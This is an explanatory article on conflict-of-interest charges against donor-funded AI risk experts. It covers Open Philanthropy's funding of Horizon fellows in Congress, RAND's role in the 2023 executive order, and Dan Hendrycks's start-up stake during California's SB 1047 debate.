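# Conflict-of-interest and funding criticism of outside AI risk experts

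## What counts as a conflict of interest for an AI risk expert?

Outside AI risk experts are researchers, advisers and advocates who warn of severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence and do not work for a company that builds it. They testify to legislatures, staff think tanks, help draft bills and publish forecasts of what AI systems may do, including causing human extinction. Few customers pay for this work, so philanthropy funds most of it, and much of that money comes from a few very rich donors. Since October 2023, reporters, technology investors, rival academics and, more recently, Trump administration officials have argued that this money, or the beliefs and business ties that come with it, makes the warnings hard to trust.

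The most careful definition of "conflict of interest" comes from medicine. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009) defines it as a situation in which a secondary interest could unduly influence a professional's judgment about a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the professional owes to the people who rely on her. For a doctor that is the patient's welfare, and for an AI risk expert it is presumably an honest estimate of the danger and advice that would reduce it. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most policies concentrate on money because it is easier to count and regulate, and *Principles* does not claim that money corrupts people more than the other interests do.

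On this definition, a conflict exists whether or not the interest affects the person's judgment. Finding one therefore doesn't show that an expert did anything wrong, but the expert can't rebut the charge by replying "I would never let that affect me." If the interest did distort the expert's judgment, the National Academies committee treated that as a different offence, such as scientific misconduct, which calls for different procedures. The committee also disliked rules against the "appearance" of a conflict, because such rules let suspicions among uninformed people or "predisposed reporters" turn into indiscriminate accusations.

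Conflicts also vary in severity, depending on the size of the secondary interest (relative to the person's income or the organisation's budget), the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. The number of people the decision affects and whether anyone reviews it also matter. Several of these factors make conflicts more serious in AI risk advice, which has few standard methods, no licensing board, and potentially enormous consequences if a government acts on it. The same is true when experts advise governments that the risk is small.

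### Four charges and their remedies

The three usual remedies for a conflict of interest are disclosure (declaring the interest), recusal (withdrawing from the decision it affects), and divestment (giving the interest up). Which of them makes sense depends on the accusation, and critics of AI risk experts have made at least four.

The simplest conflict of interest is a personal financial stake, where the expert owns shares, earns fees or runs a business whose value depends on their advice. *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, a qualitative study of the guidelines programme at Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), quotes a distinction NICE makes between two kinds of payment. A payment is "specific" if it comes from the maker of the product under review, and "non-specific" if it only comes from the same industry. By analogy, an adviser who part-owns a firm that sells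 safety audits and backs a bill requiring them has a specific interest, while an adviser whose pension fund holds technology shares has a non-specific one. To show that a financial conflict is serious, a critic needs proof of ownership, some idea of its value, dates that overlap with the advocacy, and a plausible path from the proposal to the firm's revenue. Divestment is a suitable remedy because people can usually give up shares, but it doesn't remove the conflict from advice they have already given.

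Funding dependence means that an expert or organisation relies on a donor for salaries or budget and would face ruin if it displeased that donor. A grant alone is weak evidence of dependence. More important are the donor's share of the budget, the length of the relationship, any say the donor has over findings and, above all, what happened to grantees who publicly disagreed. The National Academies committee considered payments to a whole institution generally less worrying than payments that supplement an individual's income, and long-term funding riskier than a single grant. Divestment is rarely practical here because it would mean giving up the money that pays staff. Disclosure, funding from more donors and contracts that prevent the donor from influencing the conclusions are more realistic, as is recusal when the work concerns the donor's own projects or investments.

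An accusation of ideological capture holds that a field's conclusions come from a shared creed instead of from evidence, and it need not involve money. Scholars disagree about whether this counts as a conflict of interest. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, argued that it does not. In their view, a true conflict is one that a person could in theory eliminate, that pushes judgment in a predictable direction, and whose influence can spread well beyond that person. By this standard, owning shares can be a conflict because a researcher can sell them, but she cannot shed her training or convictions. Wanting fame does not push a scientist in a predictable direction, because fame is available on either side of most controversies. *Understanding “interests”* (2025), a historical study of the idea in health care, disagrees, pointing to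 growing evidence that beliefs and career ambitions cause problems too, though it concedes that researchers have studied these less than money.

If the proposed remedy is recusal, the practical case for Bero and Grundy's position seems strong. They cite an analysis of US Food and Drug Administration advisory committees, which had removed members for "intellectual" conflicts. Every such removal led to a decision that favoured industry, and the agency had never removed anyone for supporting a drug. Bero and Grundy propose instead that panel members state their positions in writing and that panels include people who disagree. For AI policy, that would mean hearing from experts who think catastrophe is likely as well as experts who think it is fanciful.

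The charge of ideological capture may still have merit, but to establish it a critic would have to show that members of the field ignore contrary evidence, penalise dissent or simply repeat a few leaders. Funding can also have an indirect influence. Bero and Grundy compare industry sponsorship to a megaphone that amplifies one set of views until they dominate. A philanthropist could do the same for a sincere belief just by hiring people who already hold it, without anyone changing a conclusion to please the donor.

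The remaining charge is that the expert acts for a company, knowingly or not, typically by promoting rules that would burden the company's smaller rivals. Economists call the result regulatory capture, meaning that rules are shaped to benefit the firms they are meant to restrain. Agreement between an expert and a company is weak evidence of this, because both may want the same rule for unrelated reasons. Payments, contracts, jointly drafted texts, or positions that change when the company's do would be much better evidence. A record of opposing the company when their interests diverge is evidence against the charge. If a working relationship exists, the expert should disclose it and either end it or stay out of decisions that affect the firm.

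### Why an interest matters when it proves nothing

An expert's stake in a claim is not proof that the claim is false. People with large stakes are often right, and a sound argument stays sound whoever paid for it. Stakes still matter because most people who must act on AI risk cannot check the arguments, at least not in time.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of such an interest. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system is dangerous. An expert with no stake in the answer would raise the alarm 80% of the time if the system were dangerous and 20% of the time if it were safe. Because his alarm is four times as likely if the system is dangerous, it should multiply her odds by four, from one-to-four to even, which raises her estimate to 50%. Now suppose the expert has an interest that leads him to raise the alarm 60% of the time even when the system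 is safe. The multiplier falls from 4 to 80/60, or about 1.33, so the same warning should raise her estimate only from 20% to 25%, even though he may be sincere and may be right.

By the same calculation, an alarm deserves more weight than usual when it comes from an expert whose income depends on reassuring people. The calculation also explains why the ideological charge has some merit. A second disinterested expert who reached the same view independently would move the legislator from 50% to 80%, but one who would have repeated the first expert's opinion whether or not it was true should not move her at all. A long list of signatures is therefore weaker evidence if the signatories all learned the argument from the same few people.

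An expert's interests matter less when outsiders can rerun a test or inspect a proof, because they then rely much less on the expert's word. Those interests matter most for forecasts, judgments about which policies would help, and claims based on confidential information, which together make up much of the advice on AI risk.

### What medicine shows about sponsorship

Medicine has by far the best data on how much to discount findings because of a conflict of interest. Andreas Lundh and colleagues, including Lisa Bero, who argued that beliefs are not conflicts, collected it in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) for Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. They searched the literature to 2015 and included 75 papers, each of which compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other sponsors. Together the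 papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021). The reviewers expressed the differences as risk ratios, dividing the share of industry-sponsored studies with some feature by the share of other studies with it. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
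| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficacy results favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Harms results favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 implies that about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. The harms estimate is too imprecise to show whether sponsorship makes a difference.

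The sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping participants and staff unaware of who receives which treatment) and about the same on the other standard checks, and the reviewers concluded that those checks could not account for the tilt towards favourable results. A reader who finds nothing wrong with a study's methods therefore has not ruled out that tilt. Sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their own results less often, which suggests that some of the slant enters when authors interpret their findings. Still, the effect is moderate, because even if sponsorship caused the whole difference, 50 of those 64 favourable results would have appeared without it. This supports giving sponsored studies less weight rather than dismissing them.

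The figures apply only partly to policy advice. *Epistemic Corruption* points out that trials usually declare their funding and are similar enough to compare, but nobody has thousands of comparable forecasts of AI catastrophe to sort by funder. The direction of the bias is also less obvious. A drug company profits when its drug looks good, but a foundation does not clearly profit when AI looks dangerous, unless its donor has investments that would gain. Foundations also look for people who share their concerns, so grantees would agree with their funders even if grants never changed anyone's views. The medical evidence applies most closely to experts paid by AI companies to comment on rules for AI companies, whichever side they take.

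### The organisations and what they must disclose

Most of the disputes involve a few names, one of which is effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. EA took off in the 2010s around causes such as malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare, and part of the movement later prioritized AI risk (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Its reputation suffered when Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and EA's best-known backer, was convicted of fraud.

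Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest grantmaker with roots in the movement. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* reports that the couple have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own.

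The Center for AI Safety is a San Francisco research and advocacy nonprofit led by Dan Hendrycks. It is best known for a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014, organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The Horizon Institute for Public Service recruits people with technical expertise and pays for their fellowships in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

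How much outsiders can learn about such groups' funders depends on the groups' legal form. The table combines the tax rules in Chung's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025) with the election rules in the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* (2016).

| Type of organisation | Political activity | Names of large donors |
| --- | --- | --- |
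| Private foundation: a 501(c)(3) charity with few funders | No campaigning; a tax of at least 20% on lobbying spending | Public |
| Public charity: a 501(c)(3) with broader support | No campaigning; limited lobbying | The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) receives them; the public does not |
| 501(c)(4) social welfare group | Unlimited lobbying for its purpose; campaigning, if that is not its main activity | Neither the IRS nor the public routinely receives them |
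| Super PAC | Unlimited spending on elections, independent of candidates | Public, in reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) |

A charity that opts for the clearest lobbying test can spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying before a tax applies, however large it is, which is one reason research charities set up separate 501(c)(4) arms. Since the IRS (2020) changed its reporting rules, those arms need only keep donors' names in their own records. If such a group buys advertisements for or against a candidate, it must tell the FEC who gave $200 or more for that purpose. It can instead give the money to a super PAC, an option the Congressional Research Service describes in *Donor Disclosure* (2018). The super PAC then lists the group as its donor and the original source can stay hidden, which is what "dark money" usually means.

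These rules affect which conflicts become public. Critics can trace a private foundation's donors through public filings, while a company or investor who gives to a 501(c)(4) can often stay anonymous. So the number of published exposés about each side is a poor measure of how conflicted that side is.

### Main episodes, October 2023 to November 2026

- October 2023: Politico reports that Open Philanthropy's money supports Horizon fellows who work on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies.
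- March 2024: Politico examines the Future of Life Institute's cryptocurrency gift, worth about $665 million, from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.
- April 2024: Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres publish their critique of "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies that they say drive the pursuit of artificial general intelligence.
- July 2024: Pirate Wires, a technology publication, reports on Hendrycks' stake in an AI safety startup while his center's political arm co-sponsors SB 1047, a California bill on safety duties for developers of the largest models. Hendrycks says that he will divest.
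- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- August 2025: Backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launch Leading the Future, a super PAC network that opposes state AI regulation.
- October 2025: David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture. Nonprofits that have criticised OpenAI disclose that the company has subpoenaed them.
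- September 2026: The Defense Department posts the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and President Trump calls fears of AI a hoax.
- November 2026: The midterm elections end a campaign in which AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million, by the count in Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, with $27.9 million of it from the network and allies of the industry side and $44.4 million from groups that favour tighter rules.

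## What did reporters find about donor-funded AI fellows in Washington?

On October 13, 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Some of them worked for the senators leading work on plans to regulate AI. Bordelon documented the funding and placements well, but he had much less evidence for the suggestion that the fellows were steering Washington towards a focus on extinction risk and towards a licensing system that would suit the big AI companies.

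### How the money reached congressional offices

In 2022 Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz and Tuna's grantmaker, set aside nearly $3 million for a first class of fellows. The programme was run by Remco Zwetsloot, who had helped launch Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he did not yet have his own charity. Open Philanthropy therefore incubated the project, then gave launch grants to a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon trains fellows part-time for about ten weeks, helps them find a host and pays them while they work there full-time for a year or two. In 2023 most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000, and recent graduates earned $70,000.

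Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to lead on AI legislation, and all three had a Horizon fellow. So did Richard Blumenthal, who, with Josh Hawley, had just proposed a licensing regime for advanced AI. Bordelon asked each congressional host what its fellow did.

| Host | Fellow's field | Reply to Politico |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sen. Heinrich (Democrat) | AI | Always works under senior aides; the senator decides policy |
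| Sen. Rounds (Republican) | AI | No reply |
| Sen. Young (Republican) | Biosecurity | Limited part in AI policy; mostly biotechnology commission work |
| Sen. Blumenthal (Democrat) | AI; came directly from OpenAI | Would not say whether the fellow worked on licensing |
| House Science Committee | AI | Works under the direction of policy staff |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI; later hired full-time | Mostly worked on the CHIPS and Science Act |

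Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at think tanks including CSET and the RAND Corporation. Horizon listed many of the placements on its website, and none of the hosts denied having a fellow.

### Did the fellows push licensing and extinction risk?

The offices' replies made the fellows sound harmless, as one would expect given the awkward question. Bordelon had some evidence that fellows were close to the legislation. Open Philanthropy had listed "drafting legislation" among their likely tasks, and photographs showed the fellows from Heinrich's and Rounds's offices at a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. This is good evidence of access, but it doesn't show what the fellows argued for. Bordelon quoted no memo, draft or amendment in which a fellow pressed for licensing or put extinction ahead of other concerns.

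His best evidence of a push for licensing concerned Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND who was not a Horizon fellow. On April 19, 2023, Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday confirmed the email and said the document was not yet final. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, openly recommended licensing, as did Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank with Open Philanthropy grants. Researchers at organisations funded by Open Philanthropy did therefore argue for licensing, but they were established figures speaking for themselves, and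 their advocacy is weak evidence of what a junior aide in Heinrich's office was doing.

It is also unclear whether licensing would have benefited the AI companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Bordelon that only a few firms could cope with a licensing regime, which would entrench them. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies and spare start-ups that build less dangerous systems. Either could be right, depending on where a law set its threshold. The two companies with ties to Open Philanthropy disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had said in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners."

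Others repeated Bordelon's story with less caution. Four days after it ran, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in a Fortune newsletter, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. Bordelon had made a weaker claim, calling Horizon "little-known", and Horizon publishes its fellows' names.

### The rules on outside-paid staff

Bordelon traced the legal basis for the fellowships to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets universities and certain nonprofits lend people to the government while continuing to pay them. The Act is mainly used to place people in federal agencies. House and Senate offices must also follow their chambers' ethics rules, which allow fellowships paid for by outside groups as largely educational arrangements.

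Agencies do not have to report these loans to the federal Office of Personnel Management, so outsiders can't easily count them. Senator Ted Cruz complained about this in July 2024, when he asked four agencies for records of any such staff who had worked on President Biden's AI executive order. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin. Officials*, he gave Moskovitz's fellows as an example of large AI companies shaping policy from the inside. His letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) cites Bordelon's article. His complaint about missing records is sound, but he treated a foundation's grantees as company staff, which Bordelon's reporting does not support.

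Who ultimately pays these salaries also varies. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) drew on records of Benjamin Buchanan's move from Georgetown's CSET to the Biden White House, where he helped design the limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Georgetown kept paying his salary, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Taxpayers therefore paid for his White House work, although Open Philanthropy had funded almost all of CSET. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and that Trump had also used the law that allowed this arrangement to hire AI experts. A Horizon fellow's position is more awkward because donors fund the salary throughout.

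### Is a donor-paid fellow a conflict of interest?

Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, told Bordelon that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. He said they also should not draft bills or brief lawmakers on subjects where their funders could gain.

Stretton has a point under the National Academies' definition, by which a conflict exists whether or not it changes anyone's advice. Open Philanthropy openly wanted the government to act on catastrophic AI risk, and it funded the salaries of fellows who were advising the legislators who would decide whether to act. Stretton went further and described the fellows as staffers whom the AI industry had inserted into Congress. That claim is harder to defend because a foundation was paying them. It holds only if Open Philanthropy's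 ties to OpenAI and Anthropic make the foundation a proxy for those firms.

Zwetsloot defended the fellowship by saying that it does not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk, or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Levine added that Open Philanthropy had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, even while it was incubating the programme. Zwetsloot also told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon's policy is to refuse money from donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes.

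These are mostly Horizon's own descriptions of its practice, but the fellows' incentives make them somewhat more credible. Fellows and hosts choose each other, the host directs the work, and most fellows want a permanent government job afterwards. A fellow who wants such a job has more reason to please the host office than the foundation funding the program.

The claim about screening is the weakest part of the defence. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. By October 2023 that language was missing from Horizon's page about the programme. Recruitment channels can also skew the applicant pool without any screening. The effective altruism movement's website included an advertisement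 for the programme, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, among its listed opportunities, although Horizon also recruits through university careers offices.

Bero and Grundy's megaphone problem would remain even if donors had no influence over placements, because donors worried about biosecurity and advanced AI would still affect which experts a busy Senate office can find. The effect would be smaller if other donors paid for fellows with other concerns. Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed to such programmes, namely TechCongress and the fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Some of the money for technology fellows comes from technology companies, which creates another conflict of interest.

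David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked only for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from." Disclosure was the least demanding remedy available, and Horizon and Open Philanthropy handled it badly. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's budget still came from Open Philanthropy.

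### Present harms and the shortage of experts

Raji's main worry, which she described to Bordelon, was that a focus on existential danger would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that Congress tends to get "one shot" at a technology before it loses interest. If he is right, the time Congress spends on extinction risk leaves less for other AI problems. Hiday, speaking for RAND, said analysts can and should discuss both kinds of risk.

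Researchers have separately tested whether warnings of extinction crowd out other concerns in public debate as a whole. For Horizon, the main question is what its fellows work on. Zwetsloot's examples included auditing AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa and a federal programme that gave out free Covid tests. He chose examples that suited his case, but they show that some fellows worked on present-day problems.

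The case for having fellows is that Congress has very few people who understand AI. In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, Founders Pledge says that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs go into government. It also quotes Cruz, who later investigated such fellowships, as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign...*, found that apparently still no member of the House directly employed anyone to work only on AI, though Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, was about to hire the first such person.

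This is a strong argument for more technical staff, but a weaker one for letting private donors supply them. Congress could pay for its own specialists, as Moran plans to. Zwetsloot has said he would prefer that, telling Bordelon he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. Until Congress does, an office that turns down a donor-paid fellow will often have to rely on lobbyists for technical advice, and lobbyists have conflicts of interest too.

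### Horizon by 2026

Horizon has grown a lot since Bordelon's article. According to its call for the 2027 class, posted by Binghamton University as *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026), it had more than 85 fellows and alumni in mid-2025 and more than 100 a year later. Base pay is now $78,000 for junior fellows and $130,000 for regular ones. A new senior grade, for people with at least 12 years' experience, pays at least $190,000 and usually involves advising senior decision-makers. Horizon has also started an AI Rapid Response Fellowship that places experienced professionals in executive branch offices as fast as possible. It reports that more than 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs, including at the State Department and what is now the Department of War.

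The nonprofit has placed fellows with both parties. In a critical article from the second half of 2025, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, the Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows.

Tax filings now partly answer the question Zwetsloot avoided in 2023. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from those filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024.

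| Funder | Recorded grants, 2022–2024 | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna) | $11.8 million | 39% |
| National Philanthropic Trust | $7.5 million | 25% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $6.5 million | 22% |
| Eight others | $4.3 million | 14% |

Moskovitz and Tuna supplied at least 39% of Horizon's recorded funding. Their share could be higher, because the next two funders mostly manage donor-advised funds, which let rich people give without being named in the recipient's public filings. Almost half of Horizon's recorded funding therefore has no publicly identifiable original source. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its many donors "span the ideological spectrum", and it has named the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund as one of them. Horizon depends on Moskovitz and Tuna less than CSET did in its early years, but losing their money would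 still hurt it badly.

### Has anyone traced a bill or a vote to a fellow?

Neither Bordelon nor the Washington Examiner tied any bill's text or any member's vote to a Horizon fellow. The Examiner came closest with the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the bill in August 2025. He had hosted a Horizon fellow, and while the fellow was there, his office had worked with Elizabeth Warren's office on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks's office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

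The Examiner also found two profiles on Horizon's site that mention export controls. One fellow had done work supporting them at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Many effective altruists favour export controls, but so do national security hawks, and a Republican senator would probably be suspicious of China without a donor-paid aide's influence. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism. Some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation.

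The fact that no bill has been traced to a fellow is only weak evidence that fellows have no influence, because congressional staff draft in their bosses' names and offices rarely discuss who wrote what. A researcher could look for emails and early drafts, or check whether members' positions changed more after a fellow arrived than those of similar members without one. That comparison would be tricky, since members who already care about AI are the most likely to want a fellow. Fellows presumably have some influence on the offices they advise, and if they had none, Horizon would be wasting its donors' money. It is unknown whether they push offices toward the donors' views more than other qualified staff would.

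### RAND and the 2023 executive order

Reporters came much closer to linking donor money to a specific text in the case of RAND. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million that October, and its later notices list $2.5 million in 2024 and then $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. The five grants total $34.5 million, all to be spent at Matheny's discretion. That gives the donor little control over individual findings, but it shows a close relationship with one executive, whom Politico described as a "luminary" of effective altruism. Hiday said that RAND's guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis.

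In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft Biden's October 30 executive order on AI, especially its requirement that developers of powerful systems report to the government. Politico relied on an AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting, according to a summary by Best of AI. The Washington Examiner later reported that Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023, shortly before the order came out, that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and a coming executive action. The researcher told Politico that RAND had proposed key provisions itself rather than just helping officials write up their own, and called this an "influence operation", a remark that Liberty Nation reprinted. Hiday replied that RAND exists to research important topics and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting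 Biden's Executive Order* (2023).

The recording is better evidence than anything about the Horizon fellows, although a chief executive talking to his own staff has reason to make their work sound important. It supports the claim that RAND influenced the order, but it does not show that Open Philanthropy's money changed RAND's advice. Alstott was already circulating a detailed licensing proposal in the same month as the first of these grants, so he had probably reached his views before the money could affect them. More likely, Open Philanthropy funded people who already agreed with it, which gave them more staff and reach. Fortune (2025) reported that Trump repealed the order within hours of returning to the White House in January 2025, so whatever RAND had won in it lasted less than 15 months.

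### The House Science Committee's letter

RAND's funding became an issue in Congress soon after the order was issued. The order had led the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, to start setting up an AI Safety Institute. On December 14, 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director about the institute's research grants, as the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee announced in *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research Funding* (2023).

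The lawmakers had two complaints, one about procedure and one about quality, which Politico covered in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. According to a committee spokesperson, NIST staff had said on November 2 that the agency would fund two outside groups without any apparent competition, and then did not mention the plan at a public session or a later briefing. The lawmakers also wrote that AI safety groups often "hide behind secrecy" and offer no evidence for their claims, and in a footnote they cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons that had not gone through academic peer review.

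The lawmakers did not name RAND as an intended recipient. Politico's evidence that it was one came from two anonymous people, one of whom worked on AI policy at a major technology company, which had its own interest in who would define AI safety. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had not made any decisions. The letter is still the most substantial official criticism in this episode, because its signatories raised questions about competition and evidence that would matter whoever had funded RAND.

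The letter did not attack the institute itself. In February 2024, three of the six signatories, Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren, joined a request for an extra $10 million to establish it, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024). The institute has since continued through a change of government as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it, Fortune (2026) reported.

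## Did Dan Hendrycks stand to profit from California's SB 1047?

In early July 2024, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, was campaigning for SB 1047 while he held a stake in Gray Swan, a start-up that sells tools for testing and securing AI systems. His center's political arm had co-sponsored the bill. None of the reporting on Horizon's fellows showed that they owned anything a new AI law would make more valuable. Hendrycks's stake was a conflict of interest under the National Academies' definition, and he would probably have made some money from it if the bill had become law. The sum looks small, though, because the bill applied to few companies and the compulsory audits at the centre of the accusation were a poor match for what Gray Swan sold.

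### What the bill required, and of whom

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to developers of "covered models", meaning models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, at a computing cost above $100 million. It also applied to companies that further trained a covered model, if that training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but only the legislature could change the dollar thresholds, apart from inflation adjustments.

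Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol with a testing procedure. The tests had to assess the risk of "critical harm", which mostly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Before release, the developer had to run the tests, record them in enough detail for someone else to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

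The Attorney General could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million minimum, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

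### The Center's part in the bill

In California, a bill's "author" is the legislator who carries it, and its "sponsors" are outside groups that propose it or help develop and promote it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June hearing, *SB 1047* (2024), lists three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode Justice, a youth group.

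Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, said on a May 2024 podcast quoted by Pirate Wires that Wiener had published a statement of intent in mid-2023 and then asked the future co-sponsors for help developing it. The Center set up the Action Fund partly because Wiener and other policymakers kept asking for advice, and it wanted an organisation that could do more direct policy work than a 501(c)(3) charity can. Calvin later told Pirate Wires that the fund was created after Wiener had asked about co-sponsorship. The corrected article puts that request after the fund's creation, but in both accounts Wiener approached the Center first.

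Sources disagree about who wrote the bill. Pirate Wires said that the Action Fund had written it "in all but name", and repeated the charge about the Center and Hendrycks in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. Calvin said that the fund gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Scott Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to the bill, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that many of its specifics came from the three co-sponsors. He relied on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters. One major provision, a public computing cluster called CalCompute, came from Economic Security. The Center probably had a lot of influence over the technical sections, but Assembly committees rewrote several of them, including the one on audits.

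### The order of events

Most of the important dates fall within ten weeks of 2024.

- May 21: The Senate passes the bill by 32 votes to 1.
- June 18: The Assembly's privacy committee considers amendments that make outside audits compulsory.
- July 2: Hendrycks testifies for the bill before the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which passes it the same day.
- July 16: Gray Swan, which has been working in secret, launches publicly.
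- July 17: Hendrycks replies on social media to people who say that he has a conflict of interest.
- July 19: Pirate Wires publishes its article.
- July 25: Gray Swan announces that Hendrycks will give up his stake.

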